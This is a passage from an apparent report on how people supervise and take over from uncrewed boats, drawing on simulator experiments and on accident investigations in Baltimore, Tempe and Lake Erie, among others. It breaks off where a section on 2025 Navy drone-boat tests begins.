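The best evidence on takeovers comes from a Norwegian experiment that simulated the milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) analysed the takeovers of 32 people in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. Half were licensed navigators and half were regular video game players. Participants watched one ferry in light traffic or three in heavier traffic. When a boat approached, the ferry automatically slowed and stopped to let the boat pass, which put the ferry in the path of a second boat. The participant then had to switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick.

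The researchers varied how long the operator had before the collision (20 or 60 seconds), whether the system gave a warning, and whether the operator had been watching for 5 or 30 minutes. With 60 seconds, every operator took over in time. With 20 seconds, the share who managed it depended on the other conditions:

| 20 seconds available | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry | 100% | 75% |
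| Three ferries | 75% | 0% |

Each condition had only a handful of trials, so the exact percentages mean little. But operators failed some takeovers when one difficulty was added and all of them when both were, as one would expect if they need time to find the right ferry before they can start to understand its problem. The experiment also varied the number of ferries and the density of traffic together, so it cannot separate their effects.

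Taking over in time also did not guarantee taking over well. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still farther away than the combined length of the ferry and the boat, about 15 metres. In their statistical model of the results, the chance of an adequate takeover was about 69 percent with 60 seconds available and 20 percent with 20 seconds. Collisions happened before takeover in ten sessions and after it in three. An examiner who recorded only whether the candidate took control before impact would have missed most of the poor takeovers.

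Neither the navigators nor the gamers outperformed the other group. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues ran the larger experiment from which these data came. Their paper, *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), reports that each group had useful skills to transfer, and that supervising three vessels, having little time and lacking decision support each reduced performance. Cheng and colleagues describe the same 32 people, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

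A 20-second delay matters more on a naval boat than on a three-knot ferry, because a USV at 20 knots covers about 200 metres in that time. Radar gives far more notice than that of a large ship, and the main risk is that the operator doesn't look. If the cameras first pick up a small boat at 200 metres, the operator is in the same position as Cheng's slowest group, even when watching the right screen. The time a takeover needs on ocean-going merchant ships is uncertain enough that Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used expert knowledge to estimate it in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*.

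Other studies, though small, broadly agree that moving from one vessel to several is hard. Arholm gave 13 men with some maritime experience one, three or six ships to monitor. Those with three or six rated their awareness lower and their workload higher than those with one. Each group had only four or five people, and all of them used the same early version of a control interface, so the result at least partly reflects that interface.

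Not every study finds that workload increases. In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, Murai (2026) had an experienced captain monitor four ships at once from replayed voyages, and recorded eye movements and heart signals. Gaze shifted with the congestion of the sea area, but mental workload stayed stable across six scenarios. Murai took this to mean that operators need experience of the ship and the area. A simpler explanation may be that the captain could not control the replayed ships, and so never had to steer one while the other three carried on. Murai's list of competences for this work does include one that single-ship training would miss, the ability to combine instrument readings that arrive with different delays.

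A Japanese ship-handling simulator study, *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* (前畑, 鈴木 and colleagues, 2026), compared single-vessel and multiple-vessel monitoring more directly. It found that safe avoidance depended on both the first judgement and reassessing it as the situation changed. This matters for fan-out because the formula counts an interaction as finished once the operator sets a boat on a safe course and turns to the next one. If the ship being avoided then alters course, the first decision is out of date and the operator is no longer watching that boat.

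Little evidence supports claims about supervising even larger numbers of boats. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, five experts imagined themselves as captains responsible for ten ferries, then overrode one real vessel in a sea trial. This was a reasonable way to collect opinions about an interface, but it did not test anyone's ability to supervise ten ferries.

### Long watches with little to do

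An operator whose boats need almost no attention has the opposite problem, underload. In 1950 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock that occasionally skipped a second and note each skip. Arholm recounts that their performance dropped sharply after about half an hour. Later researchers suggested that attention shrinks when demand is low, so less is available when demand suddenly rises. An overloaded operator usually complains but a bored one may look calm, and these researchers thought underload might be a greater concern than overload because it is harder to detect.

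Experiments in Arholm's review found that the more reliable an automated system was, the less often people noticed its failures. In a simulated flight task, participants who had been taught not to trust a decision aid completely still followed it when it was wrong, and they did worse overall than people who had no aid. Experience may not prevent overreliance. In another study, airline pilots relied on automation more than students did, although the task had nothing to do with flying. In a maritime study of 12 people, all but one of those without specific training missed a failure that set off no alarm, which is one reason to look closely at training against overreliance.

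Osga and colleagues cite some experiments in which people monitored automation well when monitoring was their only task, but badly when they also had something to do by hand. That seems to conflict with Mackworth's clock experiment, although the tasks differed in length and in how faint the signals were, and Osga and colleagues call the results unclear. The disagreement hardly matters for someone supervising several boats, because both situations arise. Steering one boat by hand is the kind of second task that makes people miss a failure on the others. When no boat needs steering, the operator is only monitoring and may miss signals as Mackworth's subjects did.

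The Norwegian ferry experiment tested how waiting affects takeovers. Veitch and colleagues found that 30 minutes of passive monitoring bored people more than 5 minutes did but had only minor effects on their performance. Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect on how quickly people took over. After the long wait, a larger share of operators kept a safe distance from both boats once they took over, but the groups were so small that this difference is probably noise.

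That result is only partly reassuring. Mackworth's subjects began to fail at about half an hour, and people in an experiment expect something to happen. A naval operator may sit through many quiet watches before anything happens. The 2024 accident on Lake Erie, in which a passively monitored research boat was run down, is closer to those conditions than any of these trials.

German insurers' researchers tested 60 drivers in a car simulator with automation that let them stop monitoring the road. After a highly distracting drive, 90 percent had looked back at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched the system off within 7 to 8, according to UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*. By that standard, 20 seconds should be ample for someone with a joystick. Many of the ferry operators still took over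 badly or late, probably because they needed time to work out what was happening. A test that timed only the switch to manual control would not measure that delay.

### What the remedies cost

The evidence is strongest for alerts. They nearly eliminated missed alarms in the Navy simulator and helped ferry operators who had only 20 seconds. But they cover only what the system can detect, and an operator who gets used to them may stop searching for hazards the system misses. Alerts can also distract operators, as when the Navy sailors stopped watching the cameras to deal with alarms. People tire of frequent alerts too, as the McCain's captain did. Osga and colleagues expected that reminders to check each boat, timed only by its speed and the known traffic, would annoy operators until they found ways around them.

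One proposal is a more selective reminder based on eye tracking. Software that followed an operator's eyes could estimate whether they had searched long enough to find a small object, and prompt them to move on or keep looking. In a laboratory test, people took an average of 5.3 seconds and 18 eye movements to find a single dark pixel on an otherwise empty horizon. Waves, glare and a poor video link would all lengthen the search, so 5.3 seconds is a minimum estimate of the average time needed to check one camera properly. The operator has to repeat that check for every boat.

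Alerts can reach an operator by touch as well as by sight. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that touch signals, with or without a visual display, raised awareness compared with a visual display alone and did not raise workload. Touch alerts are promising for an operator already watching six camera views, although a vibration cannot describe a crossing ship. The experiment used ground and air vehicles, and it measured awareness with SART, a self-rating scale, so participants may have felt better informed without detecting more.

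Another remedy is to have the boat's software display what it has detected and its planned actions. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on collision-avoidance systems, found that showing operators the system's reasoning affected their awareness and task performance but not their mental workload, and recommended showing it. Such a display would help in the crossing situation described earlier, where the operator could not tell whether a five-degree turn was the whole manoeuvre or only the start.

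Explanations take up screen space and reading time, and a person supervising several boats has little of either to spare. Arholm reports that when researchers asked six bridge officers what a shore operator would need to know, the answers came to 165 items. Displaying them all for each of six boats would mean 990 items. Someone has to choose which to show, but Arholm cites Endsley's warning that filtering information, or making some of it too prominent, can make operators lose sight of the whole situation. A clear explanation of a wrong plan may also make the plan more persuasive.

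Adaptive automation would change how much it helps according to how busy the operator is. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes estimating the operator's state in real time and adjusting what the system explains and when. The idea suits a job that alternates between boredom and overload, but it is still a proposal, and the McCain collision is a reason for caution. If a system takes on more of the steering when it estimates that the operator is overloaded, it changes mode without an order when the operator is least likely to notice.

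A milder version shows operators when they will be busy and lets them reschedule. For instance, software could warn that two boats will reach difficult waypoints at the same time in ten minutes, so that the operator can slow one now. Osga and colleagues favoured such displays, but they also cited a drone experiment in which operators became so absorbed in improving the future schedule that they neglected immediate problems.

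The last remedy is to add operators. Two operators with two boats could take one each, or one could navigate both boats while the other watches the sensors for both. Osga and colleagues cite research in which dividing the work by role gave better results. A specialist navigator does not have to stop to study a sonar picture. But the two operators have to talk more, because the navigator no longer sees what the sensor operator sees. Osga and colleagues also discuss a model of USV missions that predicted high workload from communication. Shared displays can reduce this workload by letting each person see what the other is doing.

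The Royal Netherlands Navy and the research institute MARIN have tried larger teams. Over two days, 12 naval professionals operated a simulated frigate accompanied by four USVs, and dealt with a suspicious vessel and a propulsion failure on one of the USVs. MARIN's *Immersive A/B testing* (2026) compared six operators in four places, including a technical analyst ashore, with four operators in two places. The larger team had lower workload on both physiological and self-reported measures, coordinated more smoothly and performed the mission better. The results are preliminary, and the two teams differed in size, specialisation and location, so the benefit may have come from having two more people. If so, achieving it meant giving up the reduction in staff that a higher fan-out was supposed to provide.

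## Baltimore, 2024: an autonomous boat under test strikes a rowing scull

On 7 August 2024, VICAR 602, a 16-foot autonomous boat, ran into a 27-foot rowing scull from a local club on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water moments before the impact, and the scull was a total loss. The test VICAR 602 was undergoing required its anti-collision system to be off, and the crew of a second boat was supposed to be watching it. Unlike the ferry operators in the Norwegian experiment, who had to notice when the automation was getting into trouble, the Baltimore crew should have known before the test began that the boat would not avoid anyone.

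The US Coast Guard investigated the collision and later issued a "finding of concern", a notice that publicises unsafe conditions that contributed to one accident and could contribute to others. Most of the account below comes from that notice, as reprinted in Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*.

### The boat and the people watching it

VICAR 602 was probably a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a small USV that BlackSea Technologies builds beside the Patapsco, largely for the US Navy. The notice describes it only as an autonomous vessel, but its length, the river and the test arrangement all fit a GARC. The Maryland Department of Commerce says every GARC goes through quality-control trials on the Patapsco, with an operator controlling it from another boat.

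The Navy was then moving from experimenting with these boats to buying them in quantity. The U.S. Navy (2024) announced that the first four reached its USV squadron in San Diego in February 2024, and the U.S. Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025) dates the production contract to July 2024, a month before the collision. The Banner reported that the boats have a top speed of about 45 mph and that, according to executives, the factory was making 32 a month by October 2025. At that production rate, a crew may run river trials several times a week, usually without incident, and that routine makes it easier to go out one person short.

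When the two craft collided, the observing boat was just north of them, but to prevent the collision its observers needed to watch the water ahead of VICAR 602 as well as the vessel itself. A scull is low, narrow and easy to miss, and its rower normally faces backwards and has to turn round to see what is coming. VICAR 602 had nobody aboard and its anti-collision system was off, so the observers were probably the only people in a position to see the danger early.

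There were also fewer of them than the test plan required. A test like this involves at least three jobs: driving the observing boat, running the test (sending commands and checking how the USV responds) and keeping a lookout around the USV. If only two people turn up, somebody has to combine jobs, and the lookout is the easiest to neglect. Driving needs constant attention and somebody has to record the test results, but neglecting the lookout has no consequences until something like a scull appears.

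### Five contributing factors

The Coast Guard found that several factors contributed to the collision. The observers did not remain attentive, comply with the planned crew requirements, keep to the proposed testing location, or follow the proposed procedures. The boat's collision avoidance system was also disabled during the test.

Of these factors, inattention looks most like a training problem, but it is also partly a staffing problem. A course can teach people how to scan a stretch of water, what a scull looks like at a distance, and how quickly attention fades on an uneventful watch. But knowing that attention fades does not keep a lookout alert. The usual remedy is to relieve the lookout regularly, which requires a spare person.

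Training could have helped the crew keep to the planned location and procedures if they did not know the plan or did not see the point of it. The test location is a safety measure, though it is easy to treat as an administrative detail. Whoever chose it presumably considered what other traffic would be there, and a crew that moves the test loses the benefit of that judgment. If the crew knew all this and departed from the plan anyway, more training would have done little. They would have needed a supervisor with the authority to cancel the trial and the willingness to use it.

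Training could not have fixed the staffing failure that left the test short of people, but it could have taught those who did turn up to refuse to start without the others.

Disabling the collision avoidance system was a test design choice and not necessarily a mistake, because a boat that keeps swerving away from traffic may be impossible to test for something else, such as how accurately it holds a course. The company might still have kept some protection by running the trial in water closed to other craft, or by leaving the sensor alarms on while preventing the software from steering. The second option would work only if the system allowed its warnings and manoeuvres to be switched off separately.

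Leaving the system on might not have protected the rower, because a small hull of wood or carbon fibre reflects radar poorly. The notice does not establish that VICAR 602's system would have detected the scull.

With the anti-collision software disabled, the plan relied on a full crew, an agreed place and agreed procedures to keep the boat away from other people. Each departure from the plan removed some of that protection. A crew may well regard going out one person short as a minor lapse on an ordinary day, and fail to see that it is much more serious when the software is off.

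### What the Coast Guard recommended

The notice recommends that owners and operators of autonomous vessels review how they train operators and consider setting a minimum number of crew to observe tests. At the start of a project, companies should contact the Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for safety in a harbour, and submit a written overview of the vessel's capabilities, the testing area and schedule, and the measures to reduce risk. They should immediately report any deviation from the plan and explain how they will manage the risk, especially when they deactivate collision avoidance or another safety feature. They should also notify the Coast Guard before and after testing.

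Reporting deviations is probably the most useful of these. A crew may well reconsider starting the test if it first has to phone an outside official to report that it is one person short and the anti-collision system is off.

All of it is voluntary, however, because a finding of concern is meant to educate and creates no new requirement. The advice to "consider establishing" a minimum crew is also weak, since the crew in this collision had ignored the number already in its plan. A larger number would not have helped unless somebody checked the crew against it before the boat left the dock.

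The measures also don't require the company to contact other users of the river, the people most at risk, though they do require it to keep the Coast Guard informed. The International Maritime Organization's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* (2019), which cover trials of autonomous ships, call for reasonable steps to inform third parties whom a trial might affect. In Baltimore, the company could have done this by sending its test schedule to the rowing club. That would have taken almost no effort, but the company would still have needed a lookout, since a visiting kayaker would never see the schedule.

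Three days after the Baltimore collision, a recreational boat ran down a 16-foot research USV on Lake Erie. The investigation led the NTSB to call for new rules in October 2026, according to *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026). *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the NTSB found that no standard addresses these vessels' "perceptibility, collision-avoidance and navigational safety". For now, the safety of a river trial depends mostly on the company's own plan and on whether its crew follows it.

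### A test car in Arizona

The closest parallel with a full public investigation happened on land. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo driving itself, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

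The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Uber's software had its own, weaker emergency response. When it detected a danger that called for hard braking, it waited one second without alerting the operator, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If it then calculated that braking within its limits could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

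That left the operator as the main safeguard. She had completed a three-week course in a programme that included closed-track exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and she had driven the same route 73 times with the automation on. Investigators ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. But on this trip she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

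Uber had replaced an automatic brake with a person, but it rarely checked that the person was doing the job. It had a camera pointed at her, but it usually reviewed recordings only after somebody had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers.

After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars, which removed the technical conflict that had justified switching off the Volvo systems. Those systems could then stay on during tests and protect pedestrians whether or not the operator was watching. When Volvo simulated the crash with them working, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real figures might be worse.

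The two cases differ. Uber kept the Volvo systems off on every automated drive, whereas the notice on VICAR 602 describes a system disabled for testing. An observer on a second boat also has a harder job than a driver at the wheel, because the observer must judge the gap between two other craft from the side and then act through a radio link. The Tempe case is good evidence that a trained person is a poor substitute for a safety function unless somebody also manages that person's attention.

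### Running a test with a safety function switched off

Before running such a test, a supervisor should be able to say exactly what protection is gone, because that determines the lookout's job. "Collision avoidance off" can mean that the software still shows nearby vessels on a screen but will not steer away from them, so the crew has to react to what the screen shows. It can also mean that nothing is detecting vessels at all, and the crew has to find every one by eye.

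The supervisor should also not be the only person who accepts the added risk. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that programmes document any departure from its safety precepts, give engineering reasons for it, and submit it for review by the official authorised to accept the risk. The guide is advisory and covers the design and management of whole systems, but the same steps would suit a single afternoon's trial. Writing down why the function has to be off may also show that it can stay on.

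Somebody then has to do the work the software was doing. This should be a named lookout with a clear view of the water around the test boat, a stop control the crew has tested that day, and no other duties, such as recording results or driving the observing boat. The supervisor also needs a way to notice when the lookout's attention drifts. The car industry reached a similar view after Tempe. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* makes safe operation the sole responsibility of the people who sit in automated test cars, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

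The IMO guidelines say that a trial should stop when it exceeds its safety parameters. A crew can use those parameters only if they are numbers that the supervisor has worked out beforehand. Suppose the test boat is doing 10 metres a second, a little under 20 knots, and a scull is heading towards it at 4 metres a second. The lookout takes five seconds to notice the scull and three to press the stop control, and the link adds another second. The boat then needs 40 metres and eight seconds to stop.

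- The test boat travels 90 metres before it starts to slow and 40 metres while slowing.
- The scull travels 68 metres during the same 17 seconds.

The two therefore have to be about 200 metres apart when the scull comes into view, and that leaves no margin for error. Every further second of delay adds 14 metres. A lookout who spends 20 seconds helping with the test needs another 280 metres, or about 480 in all, which may be farther than anyone can reliably pick out a scull. Carrying on as before with fewer people is not safe, but the supervisor can slow the boat, move to emptier water or bring in another person.

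Some limits apply before the boat moves. If the plan calls for three people and only two arrive, or if the agreed area is unavailable, the trial should not begin until someone with the authority to approve a new plan has done so. Enforcing these limits is probably the hardest part of the supervisor's job, because it means cancelling work when nothing has gone wrong yet and colleagues are waiting for the results.

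An examiner could test fairly cheaply whether candidates will hold off on an unsafe trial. The examiner would give the candidate a plan for a trial with collision avoidance disabled, remove one crew member that morning, and have a colleague suggest a more convenient stretch of river. Candidates who go ahead would fail, even if they would have handled the boat perfectly. If a candidate instead postpones the trial or gets a revised plan approved, the examiner can run the trial in a simulator, send in a scull, and record how far away the scull is when the candidate stops the boat.

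## Lake Erie, 2024: a passively monitored research boat is run down

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a small research USV was holding its position on Lake Erie, about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan, when a 45-foot pleasure boat ran over it at about 20 knots. The USV belonged to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency for weather and ocean science. Its remote pilot was working from home, and its navigation cameras were off. The USV had no collision avoidance system. In Baltimore three days earlier, a crew had turned off their boat's system for a test.

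The NTSB published its report, file MIR2632, on 27 October 2026. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of the impact, which happened at about 19:12. The pleasure boat heeled over and threw its operator to the deck. The USV broke up under the hull and fouled a propeller. The operator got up, stopped the engines and called for a tow. He had minor injuries, his boat needed about $100,000 of repairs, and NOAA lost a vessel worth about $186,000.

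The two boats came ashore still stuck together, according to an incident entry by NOAA (2024). On Monday, two days after the collision, several agencies responded to an unidentified craft lodged under a boat in a Monroe County harbour. WTOL's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor* reported that NOAA then said the craft was its own. Researchers had planned to guide it towards shore on Sunday morning to sample the water for harmful algae, so the USV was probably between tasks on Saturday evening.

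### How "adapted hold" worked

The USV was a SeaTrac SP-48, 15.7 feet long and shaped like a surfboard. NOAA was running it in a mode called "adapted hold", in which the pilot sets a waypoint and how far the vessel may drift from it, in this case 150 feet. When wind and waves push the vessel past that limit, it drives itself back and then drifts again, without any action by the pilot.

To do this, the software needs only the vessel's position. Schuler quotes the NTSB's finding that the USV "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action" and so could not act to avoid a collision. Nothing had failed, as the mode was not designed to respond to approaching boats.

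The 150-foot circle limits only the USV's own drift, though it could easily be mistaken for a safety zone. A boat doing 20 knots covers 150 feet in about four and a half seconds.

The word "hold" may also mislead, because it suggests that the vessel is parked. Under the collision regulations, a vessel that keeps its position with a motor is still under way, not at anchor, and the lookout duty in Rule 5 applies to it as it does to a vessel crossing the lake.

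A pilot who thought the SP-48 could operate safely on its own would find little in published descriptions to correct that belief. NOAA called it "semi-autonomous". Maritime Magazines' *USM and NOAA Utilize SeaTrac USV for Offshore Data Collection* praised an SP-48 that had sampled 31 stations over 220 nautical miles, holding position with "minimal remote pilot monitoring". SeaTrac told the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology, in UST Media's *SeaTrac SP-48 USV*, that a person drives the boat away from the dock and perhaps through a busy channel, but that it must then be able to work without human intervention. These descriptions are fair for station-keeping and data collection, but avoiding other boats is a separate ability that the SP-48 off Monroe did not have.

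### What the pilot could see

An SP-48 can carry four zoom cameras on its mast, which UST Media says help the operator's situation awareness. The boat off Monroe had its navigation cameras and video recording turned off. Cameras use power and data, which matter on a boat that may spend months at sea, so turning them off during a hold may have seemed sensible.

Without them, the pilot probably had little more than the vessel's position on a chart and some data about its condition. That display would have looked the same whether the lake was empty or a boat was about to hit the USV. In Endsley's terms, this was a Level 1 failure, a failure of perception. People in the experiments on passive monitoring missed something that was on their screens, but here even an alert pilot could not have seen the pleasure boat, because the camera was turned off.

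Press accounts of the investigation leave it unclear what else the pilot was doing that evening and how NOAA had trained them, so it is hard to say whether the pilot made a poor choice about the cameras or followed normal practice at NOAA's laboratory. The NTSB asked NOAA to change its procedures but made no recommendation about the pilot's training, which suggests that it saw the problem as mainly organisational.

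Cameras would at least have given the pilot a chance to avoid the collision, because a 45-foot boat with a raised upper deck is much easier to spot from a USV than the USV is from the boat. If the pilot had spotted the boat one nautical mile away, it would have taken three minutes to arrive at 20 knots. At only 3 knots, the USV could have moved about 90 metres in one of those minutes, which is more than enough to get out of the way if the pilot had judged the boat's course correctly.

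The pilot had few other options. The USV had no horn or other way to sound a warning, and the man at the helm of the pleasure boat was not listening to his radio. Avoiding the collision would have depended on the pilot noticing the boat in time to move the USV.

### The pleasure boat's share of the blame

The pleasure boat's operator never saw the research boat he hit. Swanson notes that the pleasure boat had no AIS, its radar mast was folded down, and the operator was monitoring neither the VHF radio nor the chartplotter. Rule 5 applies to him as much as to NOAA, and at 20 knots he was relying entirely on his eyes. He had six decades of boating experience and had taken several safe-boating courses. According to The Maritime Executive, the regulations did not require a boat of that size to have AIS, radar or a chartplotter on.

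Even a better lookout might not have seen the USV. About one foot of its hull stood above the water, the waves were about three feet high, and sunset was an hour away. The NTSB concluded that someone at the helm of a boat at cruising speed would have had a limited chance of spotting it. Raising the radar mast would probably not have helped much, because the USV's fibreglass hull would have returned little of the signal.

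The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have shown the USV's position and movements, but Schuler reports that investigators thought the radar or AIS that recreational boats in the area typically use was unlikely to detect it. Both could be true if the USV was transmitting but few local boats could receive or display the signal. AIS is still the item on Swanson's list most likely to have made a difference, and the owner was not required to buy it.

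The boat's failings did not excuse NOAA's monitoring, because they left the pilot as the boat's only lookout. The USV could not avoid other vessels, and other vessels could not easily see or hear it. The NTSB found that passive monitoring was insufficient in an area that larger pleasure boats regularly cross.

The NTSB objected to the passive monitoring of this boat in this location. It seems to accept that a person ashore can keep an adequate watch over a USV if that person is actually watching. Its finding is narrower than the view Swanson attributes to a Coast Guard officer's study, which argued that uncrewed vessels fail to comply with the rules on keeping a proper watch.

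### Six recommendations

In two of its six recommendations, the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to set nationwide safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including standards for visibility and collision avoidance, and then to write them into federal regulations. In a third, it asked SeaTrac to redesign the SP-48, as far as practicable, so that other boaters can see it more easily.

The other three recommendations are for NOAA. It should require its uncrewed vessels to be visible enough to other boaters where they operate, test them against the kinds of traffic they are likely to meet, and require remote monitoring that suits each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.

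The testing would be cheap. NOAA could have someone drive a typical local boat towards an SP-48 at cruising speed and record how far away the driver first sees it. If that distance is 100 metres, a driver doing 20 knots has about ten seconds to react, and the pilot ashore can't count on other boats to keep clear.

The recommendation on monitoring matters most for preparing operators, and the word "actual" is central to it. An operator has to know what this particular vessel can do with the equipment fitted and switched on today, and can't learn that from the label "semi-autonomous". The table below illustrates how a navy or a research agency might turn the recommendation into a rule. The NTSB did not set these levels.

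| Mode | Traffic | Watch required (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Holding position, no collision avoidance | Almost none, as in water closed to other craft | Alarms for drift and lost contact, with a camera check at set intervals |
| Holding position, no collision avoidance | Regular pleasure boats, as off Monroe | One person watching the cameras continuously, with no other duties |
| Following a route, no collision avoidance | Regular pleasure boats | The same, with the controls ready for an immediate takeover |
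| Following a route, collision avoidance tested in similar traffic | Light, mostly large ships | Alerts and regular camera checks; one person may supervise several vessels |
| Following a route, collision avoidance tested in similar traffic | Many small craft | One person watching continuously, since sensors may miss low boats |
| Active control | Harbour | One person steering and another keeping a lookout |

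The first two rows differ only in traffic. A USV can therefore need a much closer watch than it did an hour ago, even though its mode hasn't changed. A lake that is nearly empty on a weekday morning may be busy on a Saturday evening in August. The operator has to notice the change and either start watching continuously or move the vessel somewhere quieter. If the cameras fail, the operator can only move the vessel.

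Checking the cameras now and then would not have been enough off Monroe. If a boat takes three minutes to arrive from the edge of the camera's view, and the pilot needs half a minute to decide where to move the USV and one minute to move it, the pilot has to look at least every 90 seconds, which leaves little time for other work. In fan-out terms, the USV's neglect time in traffic was about a minute and a half, even though a vessel on hold can keep station by itself for days.

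A more capable vessel may still be monitored closely. In summer 2026 the Coast Guard planned to run Saildrone USVs on the Great Lakes. According to a U.S. Coast Guard news release (2026), they are highly visible, carry radar, cameras and collision-avoidance software, and are monitored around the clock by people who can take manual control. This is the Coast Guard's description of its own programme, so it is not evidence of how well the monitoring works. These vessels were to have both the automatic protection and the continuous human watch that NOAA's SP-48 lacked.

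NOAA had revised its guidance before the NTSB reported. NOAA's manual for uncrewed marine systems (2025) sets operating standards for the whole agency and allows individual programmes to write supplementary policies for their own missions. This is reasonable, since an SP-48 near a marina and a glider in mid-ocean need different rules, but a programme could also decide that a vessel on hold needs little watching. The NTSB was still asking NOAA to revise its procedures nineteen months after the manual was issued.

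### Coast Guard policies that stayed in draft

When the collision happened, the Coast Guard had been working on national policy for such vessels for almost four years. It had drafted a circular on best practices for autonomous ships and unmanned maritime systems in September 2020, and an internal instruction on "Autonomous and Remote Controlled Vessel Activities" had been in draft since July 2021. According to the NTSB passage that Swanson reprints, the two documents were meant to define terms, provide frameworks for operations and for reducing risk, and divide roles and responsibilities. Neither had been published when the NTSB reported in October 2026.

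These drafts might not have prevented the SP-48 from being run down. Circulars of this kind generally give guidance, and NOAA could have followed a best-practice document and still believed it could turn off the cameras. But a published division of responsibilities would have given NOAA a reason to ask who was keeping the lookout while the vessel was on hold.

In May 2024, three months before the collision, the U.S. Coast Guard updated a policy letter on human-supervised testing of remotely controlled and autonomous systems. The letter addressed testing, whereas NOAA was using its boat for routine research.

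In June 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard published a work instruction, *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026). According to its announcement, *Coast Guard Assistant Commandant for Prevention Policy (CG-5P) Publishes Guidance* (2026), the instruction guides Captains of the Port and marine inspection officers when they evaluate these operations. It imposes no legal requirements, and operators may comply with existing law in other ways, so the gap that the NTSB wants federal regulations to fill remains.

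### A British collision still without published causes

On 19 September 2025, just over a year after the Lake Erie accident, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend hit X18, a survey USV owned by XOCEAN. They collided at 12:13 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm in the North Sea, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. Iceni Legend, 22.4 metres long, was taking technicians to a turbine. X18, which was 4.58 metres long and slightly shorter than the SP-48, was carrying out an underwater survey. None of the six people aboard Iceni Legend was hurt, and the vessel returned to port taking on water through its damaged bow. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck.

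The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has finished investigating, but its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (September 2026) gives only the facts, not the causes. MAIB was then still preparing a draft of the full report, which was due to go to the parties for 30 days of comment. Investigators examined the conditions on the day, whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the regulation of uncrewed vessels. The NTSB covered much the same subjects in its Lake Erie investigation, though MAIB may reach different conclusions.

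CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for mariners, describes a collision that sounds similar in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. The crewed vessel was reportedly heading into glare near a wind farm and did not see a low USV. The account names neither vessel and is not an official investigation, so its explanation does not establish what caused the X18 collision.

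CHIRP concentrates on the crewed vessel. It questions whether the crew were using radar and AIS properly and advises mariners to slow down in glare. It also suggests that regulators consider mandatory tracking or notification for USVs. It says much less about the people supervising the USV, whereas the NTSB made their monitoring one of its main findings.

MAIB's interim report does not mention who was supervising X18 or what they could see. It lists the vessel's minimum safe manning as zero, but that figure covers people aboard. A USV with nobody aboard can still need someone ashore to watch it full-time.

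## California, 2025: an unintended command, a collision and a lost satellite link in Navy tests

In Baltimore and on Lake Erie, one team was responsible for one boat. The US Navy's 2025 tests off California involved up to thirty USVs at a time, with hulls from two builders, control software from other companies, and crews in towboats alongside. Three of these tests went wrong that summer. On 23 June, a USV under tow started its engine and capsized the boat towing it. In July, a moving USV ran over one that had stalled. In August, a Starlink satellite network outage cut contact with about two dozen USVs for almost an hour.

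The Navy does not appear to have published a full investigation of any of these events. It made a short statement about the June event, declined to comment on the July one and did not respond to questions about the August one. Most other details come from journalists citing anonymous sources or internal documents, so the evidence is weaker than that in the NTSB's reports on the McCain and Lake Erie collisions.

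### Who can start the engine

The June test was part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to buy thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, had acquired some of the technology for the tests.

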